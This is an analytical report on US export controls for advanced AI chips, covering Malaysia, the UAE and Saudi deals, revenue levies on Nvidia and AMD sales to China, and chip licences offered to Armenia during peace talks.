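John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule, saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The administration's policy was less strict than his statement suggested. Officials had been considering sales of some powerful chips to China case by case since January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

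The administration issued the rule on the day President Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The timing may have been a coincidence, since the administration was under pressure after the Nvidia scandal. But the rule gave Trump something new to trade, because officials review applications case by case and can approve more rentals if relations improve.

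Chinese AI companies are likely to adapt to the rule. SemiAnalysis expects them to move training to data centres inside China and keep using foreign ones to run their finished models. Training in China would make them more dependent on Huawei's chips and on whatever Nvidia chips Washington licenses for China. If many of them turn to Huawei, the rule could make Huawei a stronger competitor, which would weaken American licences because much of their value comes from Huawei's weakness.

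### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had a great deal at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Projects that counted on demand from Chinese AI companies were in the most danger, and investors and lenders began to reconsider the risks.

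Malaysia's government responded cautiously at first, saying on 18 November that its data centres had to comply. Investment, Trade and Industry Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the status of data centres that serve third parties. Malaysia was also investigating alleged re-exports of chips, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

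By 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had taken a firmer position. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. He had concerns about the restrictions but said Malaysia also had to consider the American companies investing in its semiconductor industry.

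Anwar's distinction is hard to reconcile with the rule, which lets American buyers in Malaysia receive chips without a licence but introduces a licence requirement for everyone else. Malaysia cannot exempt Chinese or Malaysian investors from that requirement, because US jurisdiction applies to the chips wherever they are. But it can decide how much to help American investigators and how closely its own officials monitor local data centres.

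In the rule, BIS tries to influence that decision with threats. It says it will look for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies involved. Import restrictions could hurt Malaysia far beyond its data centres, since its factories export large quantities of electronics to the United States.

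### What is left to negotiate

Through these threats, the November rule uses access to chips to influence how governments behave, but it gives them much less certainty about rewards. In its summary, BIS explains how the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list, but not how a listed country could get off it. Malaysia has reason to wonder whether good conduct helps. In July 2025 it began requiring its own permits for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips, and 16 months later it was on the list anyway. Its government could now offer tighter inspections or more information about who rents its data centres, but it would have to ask American officials what it would get in return.

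The three designs would treat the same order very differently. Suppose a Malaysian company without trusted status wants 20,000 GB300s, with a combined TPP of 1.2 billion, for customers with no connection to China. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the order would have exceeded Malaysia's cap of 790 million, but the Malaysian government would have known that an arrangement with Washington could make room for it by doubling the cap to 1.58 billion. Under the withdrawn draft, the company would have needed advance clearance, but the order would have been too small to trigger the demand for investment. Under the November rule, the seller has to apply for a licence, and the Malaysian government has no published number from which to work out how many chips its companies can expect or what it would have to do to get them more.

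## What Washington asks in return: the Gulf agreements and sales to China

For its largest chip deals so far, the US government has set terms for one buyer or country at a time instead of following a general rule. It asked the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia for security guarantees, and the UAE also promised to invest in American data centres. When it allowed sales to China, it wanted a share of the revenue.

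### How a deal usually comes about

A deal usually starts with a company that wants more chips than Washington has let it buy. Suppose a state-backed firm in the Gulf wants 30,000 of Nvidia's GB300s for a new data centre. It negotiates a price and delivery dates with Nvidia or a server maker. The seller needs a purchase order before it can apply for a licence. The firm's government often supports the project with land, electricity or money.

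The chipmaker then lobbies in Washington, since it loses the sale if officials refuse. Jensen Huang did much of this lobbying himself when he ran Nvidia. Caputo and Curi (2026) write in *Scoop* that he largely convinced President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for American security, because it would keep China dependent on the United States and stop China from developing its own chips.

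Talks between the two governments can begin before or after the order. In the largest cases, White House advisers and the Commerce Secretary have led for the United States, while State has managed the wider relationship. The other side may send someone who represents both the buyer and the state. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), chairs its sovereign wealth fund and the AI company G42. He can therefore discuss military cooperation, investment and a chip order in the same meeting. He visited the White House on 18 March 2025, two months before the UAE deal. Around that time, Adamson (2025), in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, warned the administration about "mounting Emirati courtship".

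The negotiators also have to agree on security. The buyer may promise to guard the building, screen its customers and report who uses the chips, while its government promises to stop smuggling and tighten its export controls. The State Department relays any formal request for a government assurance. BIS then issues the licence and can include the buyer's duties as conditions. Promises of investment or political support usually go into a separate framework or memorandum. BIS can penalise a buyer that breaks a licence condition, but a government that invests less than it promised breaks no export law, so Washington's main remedy is to withhold later licences.

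Delivery can take months or years, and the companies report to BIS during that time. The buyer's government can still hinder the sale at this stage. For example, the Chinese government has discouraged companies from using chips that the United States had agreed to license.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump announced the main Gulf agreements during a visit in May 2025, six months before Commerce approved chips for the leading AI companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In an article for CEPA, a Washington research organisation, Matthew Eitel reported that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had agreed to acquire "several hundred thousand" Nvidia and AMD chips. In the UAE, G42 was to lead a group of American firms in building a 10-square-mile data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, enough for about 2.5 million chips.

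The UAE reportedly stood to import 500,000 chips a year, but the White House and Commerce did not mention extra chips for the country in their official statements, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Instead, the White House said the UAE would align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, protect US technology against diversion and invest in data centres in the United States.

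David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly defended the agreement. He stressed that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute", as CEPA reported. This term limits how much of the hardware the UAE controls. Companies such as Microsoft or Oracle would own much of the Abu Dhabi campus, and Emirati customers would have to rent computing power from them.

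Sacks and Lutnick appear to have had the most influence on the UAE agreement, and Commerce published its framework. State was more visible in the Saudi agreement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a Strategic AI Partnership with the Saudi foreign minister in November 2025, but signing it did not release any chips.

The licences took a long time. Middle East Eye, citing a Wall Street Journal report, reported that American officials feared China could gain access to the technology and were unsure whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon. They considered new terms for the deal while investors and technology companies waited.

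In November 2025 the Commerce Department decided to let G42 buy chips directly. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At a TPP of about 60,000 per chip, each approval covers up to about 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than two and a half times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year limit for a middle-tier country, which excluded sales to trusted companies and small orders.

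Commerce has not published the security and reporting requirements for the two companies. It wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may have been unsettled when it announced the approvals. The terms could be as strict as those of 2024, when the Biden administration made G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms before Microsoft could sell it advanced AI technology. They could also be much weaker. Representative John Moolenaar asked in May 2025 for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails", according to The Cipher Brief, and outsiders cannot judge whether he got them. Soliman, who supports the deals, wants Commerce to publish the requirements so that other buyers and investors know what to expect.

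### Matching investment in the United States

Sacks called the UAE's promise to invest in American data centres a "matching investment provision". Officials and journalists have described the match as either equal spending or equal capacity, and the two can require quite different sums.

Suppose Emirati investors spend $10 billion on a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, or $50 million per megawatt. Matching this dollar for dollar would mean investing another $10 billion in data centres in the United States. But the White House described American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", which suggests matching capacity instead. If building in Texas costs $60 million per megawatt, 200 megawatts there would cost $12 billion.

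The sum also depends on whose spending counts. If American cloud companies pay for $8 billion of the Abu Dhabi site and Emirati investors for only $2 billion, the Emiratis might have to invest either $2 billion or the full $10 billion in the United States. It is unclear from the public descriptions which amount applies.

Even a clear formula would not show how much the United States had gained. If investors were already planning to put $6 billion into American data centres, a $10 billion commitment brings in only $4 billion of new money. The UAE, for example, had announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States before the chip deal and could count part of that towards the match. Matching may still steer money into data centres that investors might otherwise have put into property or shares.

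Saudi Arabia made a looser pledge in May 2025 to invest $600 billion in the United States across many industries. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft chip rule that would have extended investment conditions to very large orders from any country.

Matching was partly an answer to the complaint that the Gulf deals take resources from American AI companies. Senate Democrats argued in 2025 that the sales would deprive American developers of chips they needed. Emirati money can pay for buildings and power plants in the United States, but it does not increase the number of chips TSMC can make, so new data centres in Texas and Abu Dhabi would draw on the same limited supply.

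### Buying without individual licences

On 10 July 2026 BIS upgraded the UAE to country group A:5 of the export regulations, which otherwise consists of NATO countries and other allies. The UAE had been in two groups that restrict exports because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Freifeld notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which countries agree on common controls. Saudi Arabia is not in the group, so its companies still need licences for advanced chips.

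The upgrade does not let everyone in the UAE buy freely. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule and a list of approved recipients, who can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- The UAE's government agencies, including its defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42.
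- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, still needs licences, but BIS says it intends to "favorably review" applications that involve it.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips approved recipients can buy, so the ceiling of 35,000 GB300s no longer restricts G42. It adds no security or reporting conditions, although a seller still needs a licence if, for example, it knows that the chips will go to a prohibited user. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, a tiny part of its workload, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

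Washington kept some leverage over the two Emirati companies because their approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must ask BIS to renew it. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what it means to "become US companies". Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to do so with mainly American owners, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Washington would then have secured a change in the ownership of the UAE's most important AI company. But Washington has not said whether Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman, or how much control the American investors would need.

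State no longer votes on individual sales to the approved recipients, but it still has a say in who joins the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide each request within 30 days "in consultation with" the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Rubio currently holds both posts, but he cannot veto the decision.

### Commerce's reasons

Commerce gave mostly military and diplomatic reasons for the upgrade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which the Biden administration granted in 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the war against Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. BIS adds in the rule that the UAE has long worked with the United States against Iran and its allies, has invested more than $1 trillion in the American economy,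 and runs effective controls on sensitive trade. BIS also wrote that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its commitment to matching investments.

This was an unusually open statement that a country's conduct in a war had affected its access to chips, but it does not show that the two governments had agreed on an exchange beforehand. According to The Jerusalem Post, Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. They seem to have wanted chips in return for help they were already giving. Other governments may conclude that supporting an American war can get them chips, whether or not anyone promised the UAE such an exchange.

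Sacks had offered a commercial reason in March 2026. He considered the decision to let the UAE buy powerful chips a turning point in making American technology dominant, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

The war also weakened the case for installing chips in the UAE just as the country gained easier access to them. It made the Gulf a more dangerous place to put expensive hardware. Just Security reported in the summer of 2026 that Iranian missiles had again hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain, and that the war threatened the region's ability to build quickly, which had been one of its main attractions.

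### The dispute over the UAE's status

Career staff at Commerce had warned against giving the UAE such wide access, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. The article's unnamed sources were three former officials who knew of the warnings and two other people. A former Commerce official said the outcome already seemed certain while staff were still writing the warnings.

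Members of Congress wanted to know whether State had agreed. In an August letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Lutnick whether State, Defense and Energy had helped analyse the risks and whether any had objected. Two weeks later, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) published, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked whether the three departments had signed off or Commerce had decided alone. They also requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls and asked what changes in Emirati behaviour had persuaded Commerce.

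In the published rule, BIS does not describe any review by the other departments. The usual voting procedure covers licence applications, not changes to the regulations, so State may have had no vote. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule would end debate within the administration over companies such as G42, whose earlier licences had been contentious. Critics might see that debate as a safeguard.

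Kamlager-Dove and Meeks overstated their case when they wrote that countries in the groups that used to include the UAE were subject to US arms embargoes. Those groups concern chemical, biological and missile technology, and the regulations list arms-embargoed countries separately. The UAE had been buying American weapons for decades.

Warren and others worry most about China. Middle East Eye relayed a Financial Times report that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei. Middle East Eye said the technology had helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and the alleged transfer involved other technology, including software, not the chips that Commerce later approved. If the report is true, it still gives serious reason to doubt G42's assurances. BIS answers such doubts in general terms,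 writing that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works closely with the authorities there to prevent diversion.

The other dispute concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that President Trump's sons helped to found. According to the Wall Street Journal, Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of it days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cite reports that the Trump family received about $187 million from the transaction. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, which brought the currency a great deal of business. Warren called the export rule "corrupt" and, citing Trump's financial disclosure, said that he had gained $263 million in connection with the World Liberty deal.

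These reports show that Emirati investors did business with the President's family and that his administration later eased the UAE's access to chips, but not that the business caused the decisions. The article on MGX finds no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings influenced Commerce, though a government would be unlikely to record such influence in a regulation. One reply, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, is that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are "no conflicts of interest", which is not very reassuring because his sons founded the company in question.

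Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the President's family. He did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked Lutnick directly and requested a reply by 2 September.

The UAE had wanted more chips long before 2025, and its help in the war could explain the upgrade without any private payment. Matching investments and help against Iran are also at least meant to serve American interests. But the investment in World Liberty goes to the company's owners and benefits the President's family, which makes it harder to know what the United States received for its chips.

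### A 15 per cent share of sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China, in return for export licences. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 US export limits, and Chinese companies reportedly bought about a million of them in 2024, according to RANE, a risk consultancy. The Trump administration blocked sales of both chips to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July.

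The companies had good reason to accept. RANE estimates that Nvidia had about 1.3 million unsold H20s, worth some $16 billion. Nvidia would keep $13.6 billion if it sold them all in China at that value and paid 15 per cent. It might get very little for them if the ban continued, since it had made the chip just for China.

RANE also connects the licences to trade talks. China had linked its rare-earth export restrictions to recent American measures, including the block on the H20. By June the two sides had agreed to remove restrictions imposed since 2 April. News of the revenue share came out just before their tariff truce was due to expire. The United States thus used the same licences to get rare earths from the Chinese government and money from American companies.

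China's government then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Regulators asked leading Chinese companies why they were buying it instead of domestic chips, and told them not to use it for government or security work. RANE saw this as a way to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which were still struggling to produce enough chips.

RANE doubted that the payments would survive a court challenge. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. The administration could argue that the companies agreed to pay voluntarily, though they had little choice if they could not sell without paying.

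### The H200 and the 25 per cent tariff

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to "approved customers in China" if the government received 25 per cent of the sales. This time the administration chose to collect its share through a tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips went through the United States so that the government could charge it.

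The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China makes this route necessary, though it does not mention a payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. It still presumes that it should refuse direct shipments, such as an H200 sent from Taiwan to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States first, as imports that the government can tax.

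The rule also requires the seller to certify that its exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the security of the building where they will be housed, and list any customers in China and several other countries who will use them remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed.

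BIS also caps a company's total exports of each product to China, measured in TPP, at half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can export no more than 500,000 to China. The cap protects the American lead in the number of these chips, but it rises as American sales grow.

These are mostly duties for companies. China's government does not have to change its export controls, its policy on rare earths or anything else.

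### What Washington approved and Nvidia delivered

Records released in November 2026 show that companies wanted to send 3.4 million chips to China and received approval for more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved and the figures for four large buyers.

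| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, and AMD's faster chips would raise that total somewhat. The November 2025 approvals for the two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, came to 4.2 billion, so Washington approved more than three times as much computing power for Chinese companies.

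All four buyers in the table are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also notes. The Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences. Being listed does not by itself bar exports to a company, and BIS has a separate definition of a military user. The approvals may therefore have been legal, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that these companies help the Chinese military.

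The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Its chairman, Brian Mast, described two firms named in Nvidia's applications as suspected "smuggling fronts". Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought approving one chip in four suggested some care. That approval rate may also mean companies asked for far more than they expected to get.

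Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. On 11 May the records still described the shipments as "approved, not shipped". In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in the latest quarter and had since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, the price CSIS's estimate implies for an H100, those sales would amount to about 96,000 chips, or 11 per cent of the number approved. Sales in earlier quarters and by AMD could raise the share.

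Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. But *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. The scandal over Huang and the new American rule on remote access may both have contributed. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said sales were also low because Beijing had not authorised imports.

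### State's position on the China sales

Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg defended the H200 sales at a press briefing in December 2025. He argued that winning the AI race required "the best innovation and the most diffusion", meaning the widest spread of American technology. He accepted that this would create more competition but thought the administration had "struck the right balance". Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported that he also confirmed that State takes part in reviewing every advanced chip licence, including those for the H200.

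A later report casts doubt on how much that review affected decisions. According to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Commerce had approved some H200 licences over the objections of State, Energy and Defense. He was drawing attention to an article in The Information, a technology news site. Commerce reportedly argued that the required interagency review did not apply to the H200 and that the department could approve the sales alone.

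If Commerce did argue this, its own rule is evidence against that argument, since BIS wrote in January that it "and reviewing agencies" would decide on each H200 application. The regulations let the Operating Committee's chair approve a sale alone, although McGuire thought that at least three of the four departments had to support a licence. State has a right of appeal, but could not have used it if Commerce had treated the whole procedure as irrelevant. A BIS spokesperson said only that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", which does not mean that the agencies agreed.

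Rubio also favoured tighter controls on companies suspected of diverting chips to China. Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved action in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick had repeatedly stalled it. At an Oval Office meeting on 5 November, Rubio and the Treasury, Defense and trade chiefs argued for the controls, while Lutnick warned of a trade war with China. Commerce denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. BIS issued its remote-access rule 11 days after the meeting.

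None of this necessarily contradicts Helberg. State could support selling the H200 to reliable Chinese buyers and still oppose particular licences or want to punish smugglers. But a foreign government listening only to State's public statements would have had a poor idea of what the department's officials were recommending in private.

### Diplomacy or a levy

Both percentages are levies, or charges that the US government takes from a sale. The companies may pass the cost on to Chinese customers through higher prices, but China's government has promised nothing in return.

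The permissions to sell are harder to classify than the payments. The H20 licences were part of the rare-earth settlement, so granting them was GPU diplomacy, even though the payment was not. No Chinese concession for the H200 has been published. AsiaOne calls the H200 arrangement a special licensing agreement negotiated between Washington and Beijing, while Technopolis News describes a deal between Trump and Huang. If AsiaOne is right, China may have offered something in private. On present evidence, the arrangement looks more like a tax on an export that Washington permitted partly because of trade relations.

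A levy also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, because the Treasury earns nothing from a refusal, however good the security reasons for it. If the companies had shipped all 879,868 chips at $25,000 each, a 25 per cent tariff would have brought in about $5.5 billion. The tariff comes to at most $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

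## A full case: Armenia, a peace agreement and Nvidia licences

In 2025 American negotiators offered Armenia access to Nvidia chips while trying to settle its conflict with Azerbaijan. The two countries had fought on and off since the late 1980s, mostly over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians controlled for decades. Azerbaijan retook it in 2023, and nearly all of its Armenian population fled to Armenia. Robbie Whelan reported the offer in The Wall Street Journal in September 2026, relying on people involved in the talks, according to The Next Web.

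### Firebird's first application

The chips were for Firebird, a start-up launched in June 2025 with offices in San Francisco and Yerevan, the Armenian capital. The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project ‘Confidently’ Moving Forward* (2025) noted that the company had little track record. Its founding investor was a foundation linked to Noubar Afeyan, a venture capitalist who helped launch the biotech company Moderna. Firebird wanted to build a large data centre in Armenia, where advanced chips had required an American licence since 2023. Armenpress reported that Firebird first applied for about 6,000 GPUs.

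In a June 2025 memo about the peace process, the team of Steve Witkoff, President Trump's special envoy, proposed closer economic ties with Armenia, support for its technology industry and export licences for Firebird's chips. JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips*, which draws on the Journal's report, explains that American officials thought Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan needed visible economic gains to offset the political damage at home from an agreement with Azerbaijan.

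Kristina Kvien, then the American ambassador in Yerevan, met Nvidia's leadership to discuss AI projects, according to an embassy statement in armenia.co.il's *U.S.-Armenia tech cooperation is thriving; Ambassador Kvien receives Nvidia leadership*. She also argued for the sale in person to officials at Commerce, the licensing department, though she had no vote on the licence.

### What the memorandum promises

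On 8 August 2025 Trump hosted Pashinyan and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, at the White House. Armenia and Azerbaijan issued a joint declaration and initialled a peace treaty. Initialling confirms that both sides accept the text but does not bring the treaty into force. Trump and Pashinyan also signed three memoranda of understanding, on border security, energy, and AI and semiconductors.

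*Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S*, published by the Armenian news site Hetq, includes the full AI memorandum. On export controls, the two governments say they will "work towards achieving the necessary conditions required to elevate Armenia's assessed status". A better status could let Armenian companies buy chips with fewer individual licences, as the UAE's new status did for some buyers in July 2026. But the promise is weak even for a statement of intent, because the governments do not list the conditions or set a date, and the United States does not commit to raising Armenia's status once Armenia meets them.

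Much of the practical cooperation is about security. The governments plan to strengthen export controls and to work together to "define, identify and prevent diversion of artificial intelligence resources". They also want to train workers, encourage private investment and perhaps set up a joint science foundation. Another item, telling American companies about the "trusted export control mechanisms" that Armenia already has, could help Armenian buyers more directly.

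The memorandum does not promise any chips or mention Nvidia, Firebird or any licence. A closing clause rules out any rights or obligations under international or domestic law and any commitment of funds. If BIS had refused Firebird's application the next day, Armenia could not have claimed a breach, though it could have complained of bad faith.

The memorandum took effect when it was signed and lasts one year. Cooperation is then expected to continue for three more periods unless one government gives 60 days' written notice. If each period is also a year, the arrangement would run until August 2029.

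In May 2026 the two governments adopted a broader charter, which the Embassy of Armenia to the United States' *Charter on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026) reproduces. It became the framework for carrying out the memoranda. The charter repeats the plans to strengthen export controls and prevent diversion, but leaves out the phrase about raising Armenia's status. In it, the United States "looks forward to" the signing and ratification of the peace treaty, but does not make chips or anything else conditional on it.

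### How Congress learns of such memoranda

Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the Secretary of State must send Congress the international agreements that presidents make without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. The original act did not cover non-binding documents such as the Armenian memorandum. Congress extended it to some of these documents in 2022 because officials were using them more and legislators knew less and less about what the government was promising abroad.

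The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that the Secretary must now send the texts signed in the previous month to the party leaders in both houses and to the two foreign affairs committees every month, with a description of the legal authority for each text. State must publish this information within 120 days after a non-binding instrument takes effect. For the Armenian memorandum, that deadline was 6 December 2025.

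State has to report a non-binding instrument only if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing. Officials judge the impact partly by how important the document is to relations with another country and whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation. A memorandum that the President signed at a peace summit very probably qualifies. In any case, State published the text three weeks after the summit, in *United States Publishes Documents from Historic Armenia and Azerbaijan Meeting* (2025).

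The procedure is much less useful for finding out about the chips. An export licence is a decision on a company's application, so State does not have to report it as an instrument concluded with a foreign government. Witkoff's memo was an American planning document. The act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but an informal assurance that a licence will be granted is probably not one. Congress could therefore read the whole memorandum in August 2025 without learning that negotiators had offered Armenia chips.

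A committee can ask for a document it suspects exists. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used the act to request the arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and State later submitted them. Licence records can also become public in other ways, as the records for chip sales to China did in November 2026.

### Chips approved and chips installed

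The State Department kept working on the licence after the summit. On 12 September 2025, a delegation from its European bureau, led by Brendan Hanrahan, discussed it in Yerevan with Armenia's minister of high-tech industry, according to the ministry's *Minister of High-Tech Industry Mkhitar Hayrapetyan Meets with U.S. State Department Delegation*. The bureau may also have helped decide the department's recommendation on the licence.

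On 20 November, Pashinyan told reporters that he had lobbied Trump directly to speed up the approval, and he presented the approval as part of the provisional peace deal, The Armenian Mirror-Spectator reported. He made this connection publicly ten months before the Journal's report, which added important details.

The same day, Firebird (2025) announced that it had its licence. It credited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's "active engagement" and the efforts of the State Department, the embassy and BIS. More than three months had passed since the summit, although the government was shut down for 43 days of that time.

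The second licence was much larger. Vice President JD Vance announced it beside Pashinyan in Yerevan in February 2026, and Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* reports that it covered an additional 41,000 GB300s. Their combined TPP of nearly 2.5 billion is more than three times the AI Diffusion Rule's cap for a middle-tier country. The licence also covered more chips than either Gulf company's approval of November 2025.

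Firebird opened the first phase near the town of Hrazdan in August 2026. JAMnews reported that the company had installed more than 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the current generation at the time, and 18 megawatts of computing infrastructure.

| Date | Event | Total chips approved | Chips installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August 2025 summit | Firebird applies for about 6,000 | None | None |
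| November 2025 | First licence | About 6,000 | None |
| February 2026 | Second licence, for 41,000 | About 47,000 | None reported |
| August 2026 | Opening at Hrazdan | About 47,000 | More than 6,000 |

Firebird therefore had about as many GPUs installed at the opening as the first licence allowed. In February it had planned to have 50,000 in 2026, so it was far from that target in August.

Press reports often give a higher number, 70,000. Ostiller describes about 70,000 chips as pledged to Armenia, but Nvidia's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia* presents a similar number as Firebird's plan for the end of 2027. JAMnews reports a plan for more than 100,000 by then. Both plans exceed the 47,000 chips in the announced licences. Firebird also wants some of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which a licence for GB300s would not normally cover. Unless Washington has approved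 more chips without announcing it, Firebird will have to apply for another licence.

### Did the chips help to bring peace?

Several people close to the deal think Nvidia's involvement helped the peace effort. Kvien told the Journal that the Nvidia component was a very important piece of the puzzle, according to Aravot's *Wall Street Journal. ԱՄՆ-ն Nvidia-ի առաջատար AI չիպերի հասանելիության խոստումն օգտագործել է* (2026). Nvidia's Rev Lebaredian called his company's presence and investment in Armenia "a big factor in creating the conditions by which peace can unfold". Both know the project well, but they also worked to promote it, and Nvidia intends to invest in Firebird.

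Senator Steve Daines, who has made several official trips to the region, made the narrower claim that Firebird was the most tangible thing Pashinyan could point to and say, "Peace delivered this." If so, the chips would help Pashinyan defend the settlement at home, whether or not he would have agreed to it without them.

Pashinyan's spokeswoman, Melania Harutyunyan, called the Washington memoranda "important peace dividends" and said that peace had been the government's most important promise. She presented the chips as a benefit of peace rather than a reason for it. But the government would be unlikely to say otherwise, because its opponents already accuse Pashinyan of capitulating to Azerbaijan.

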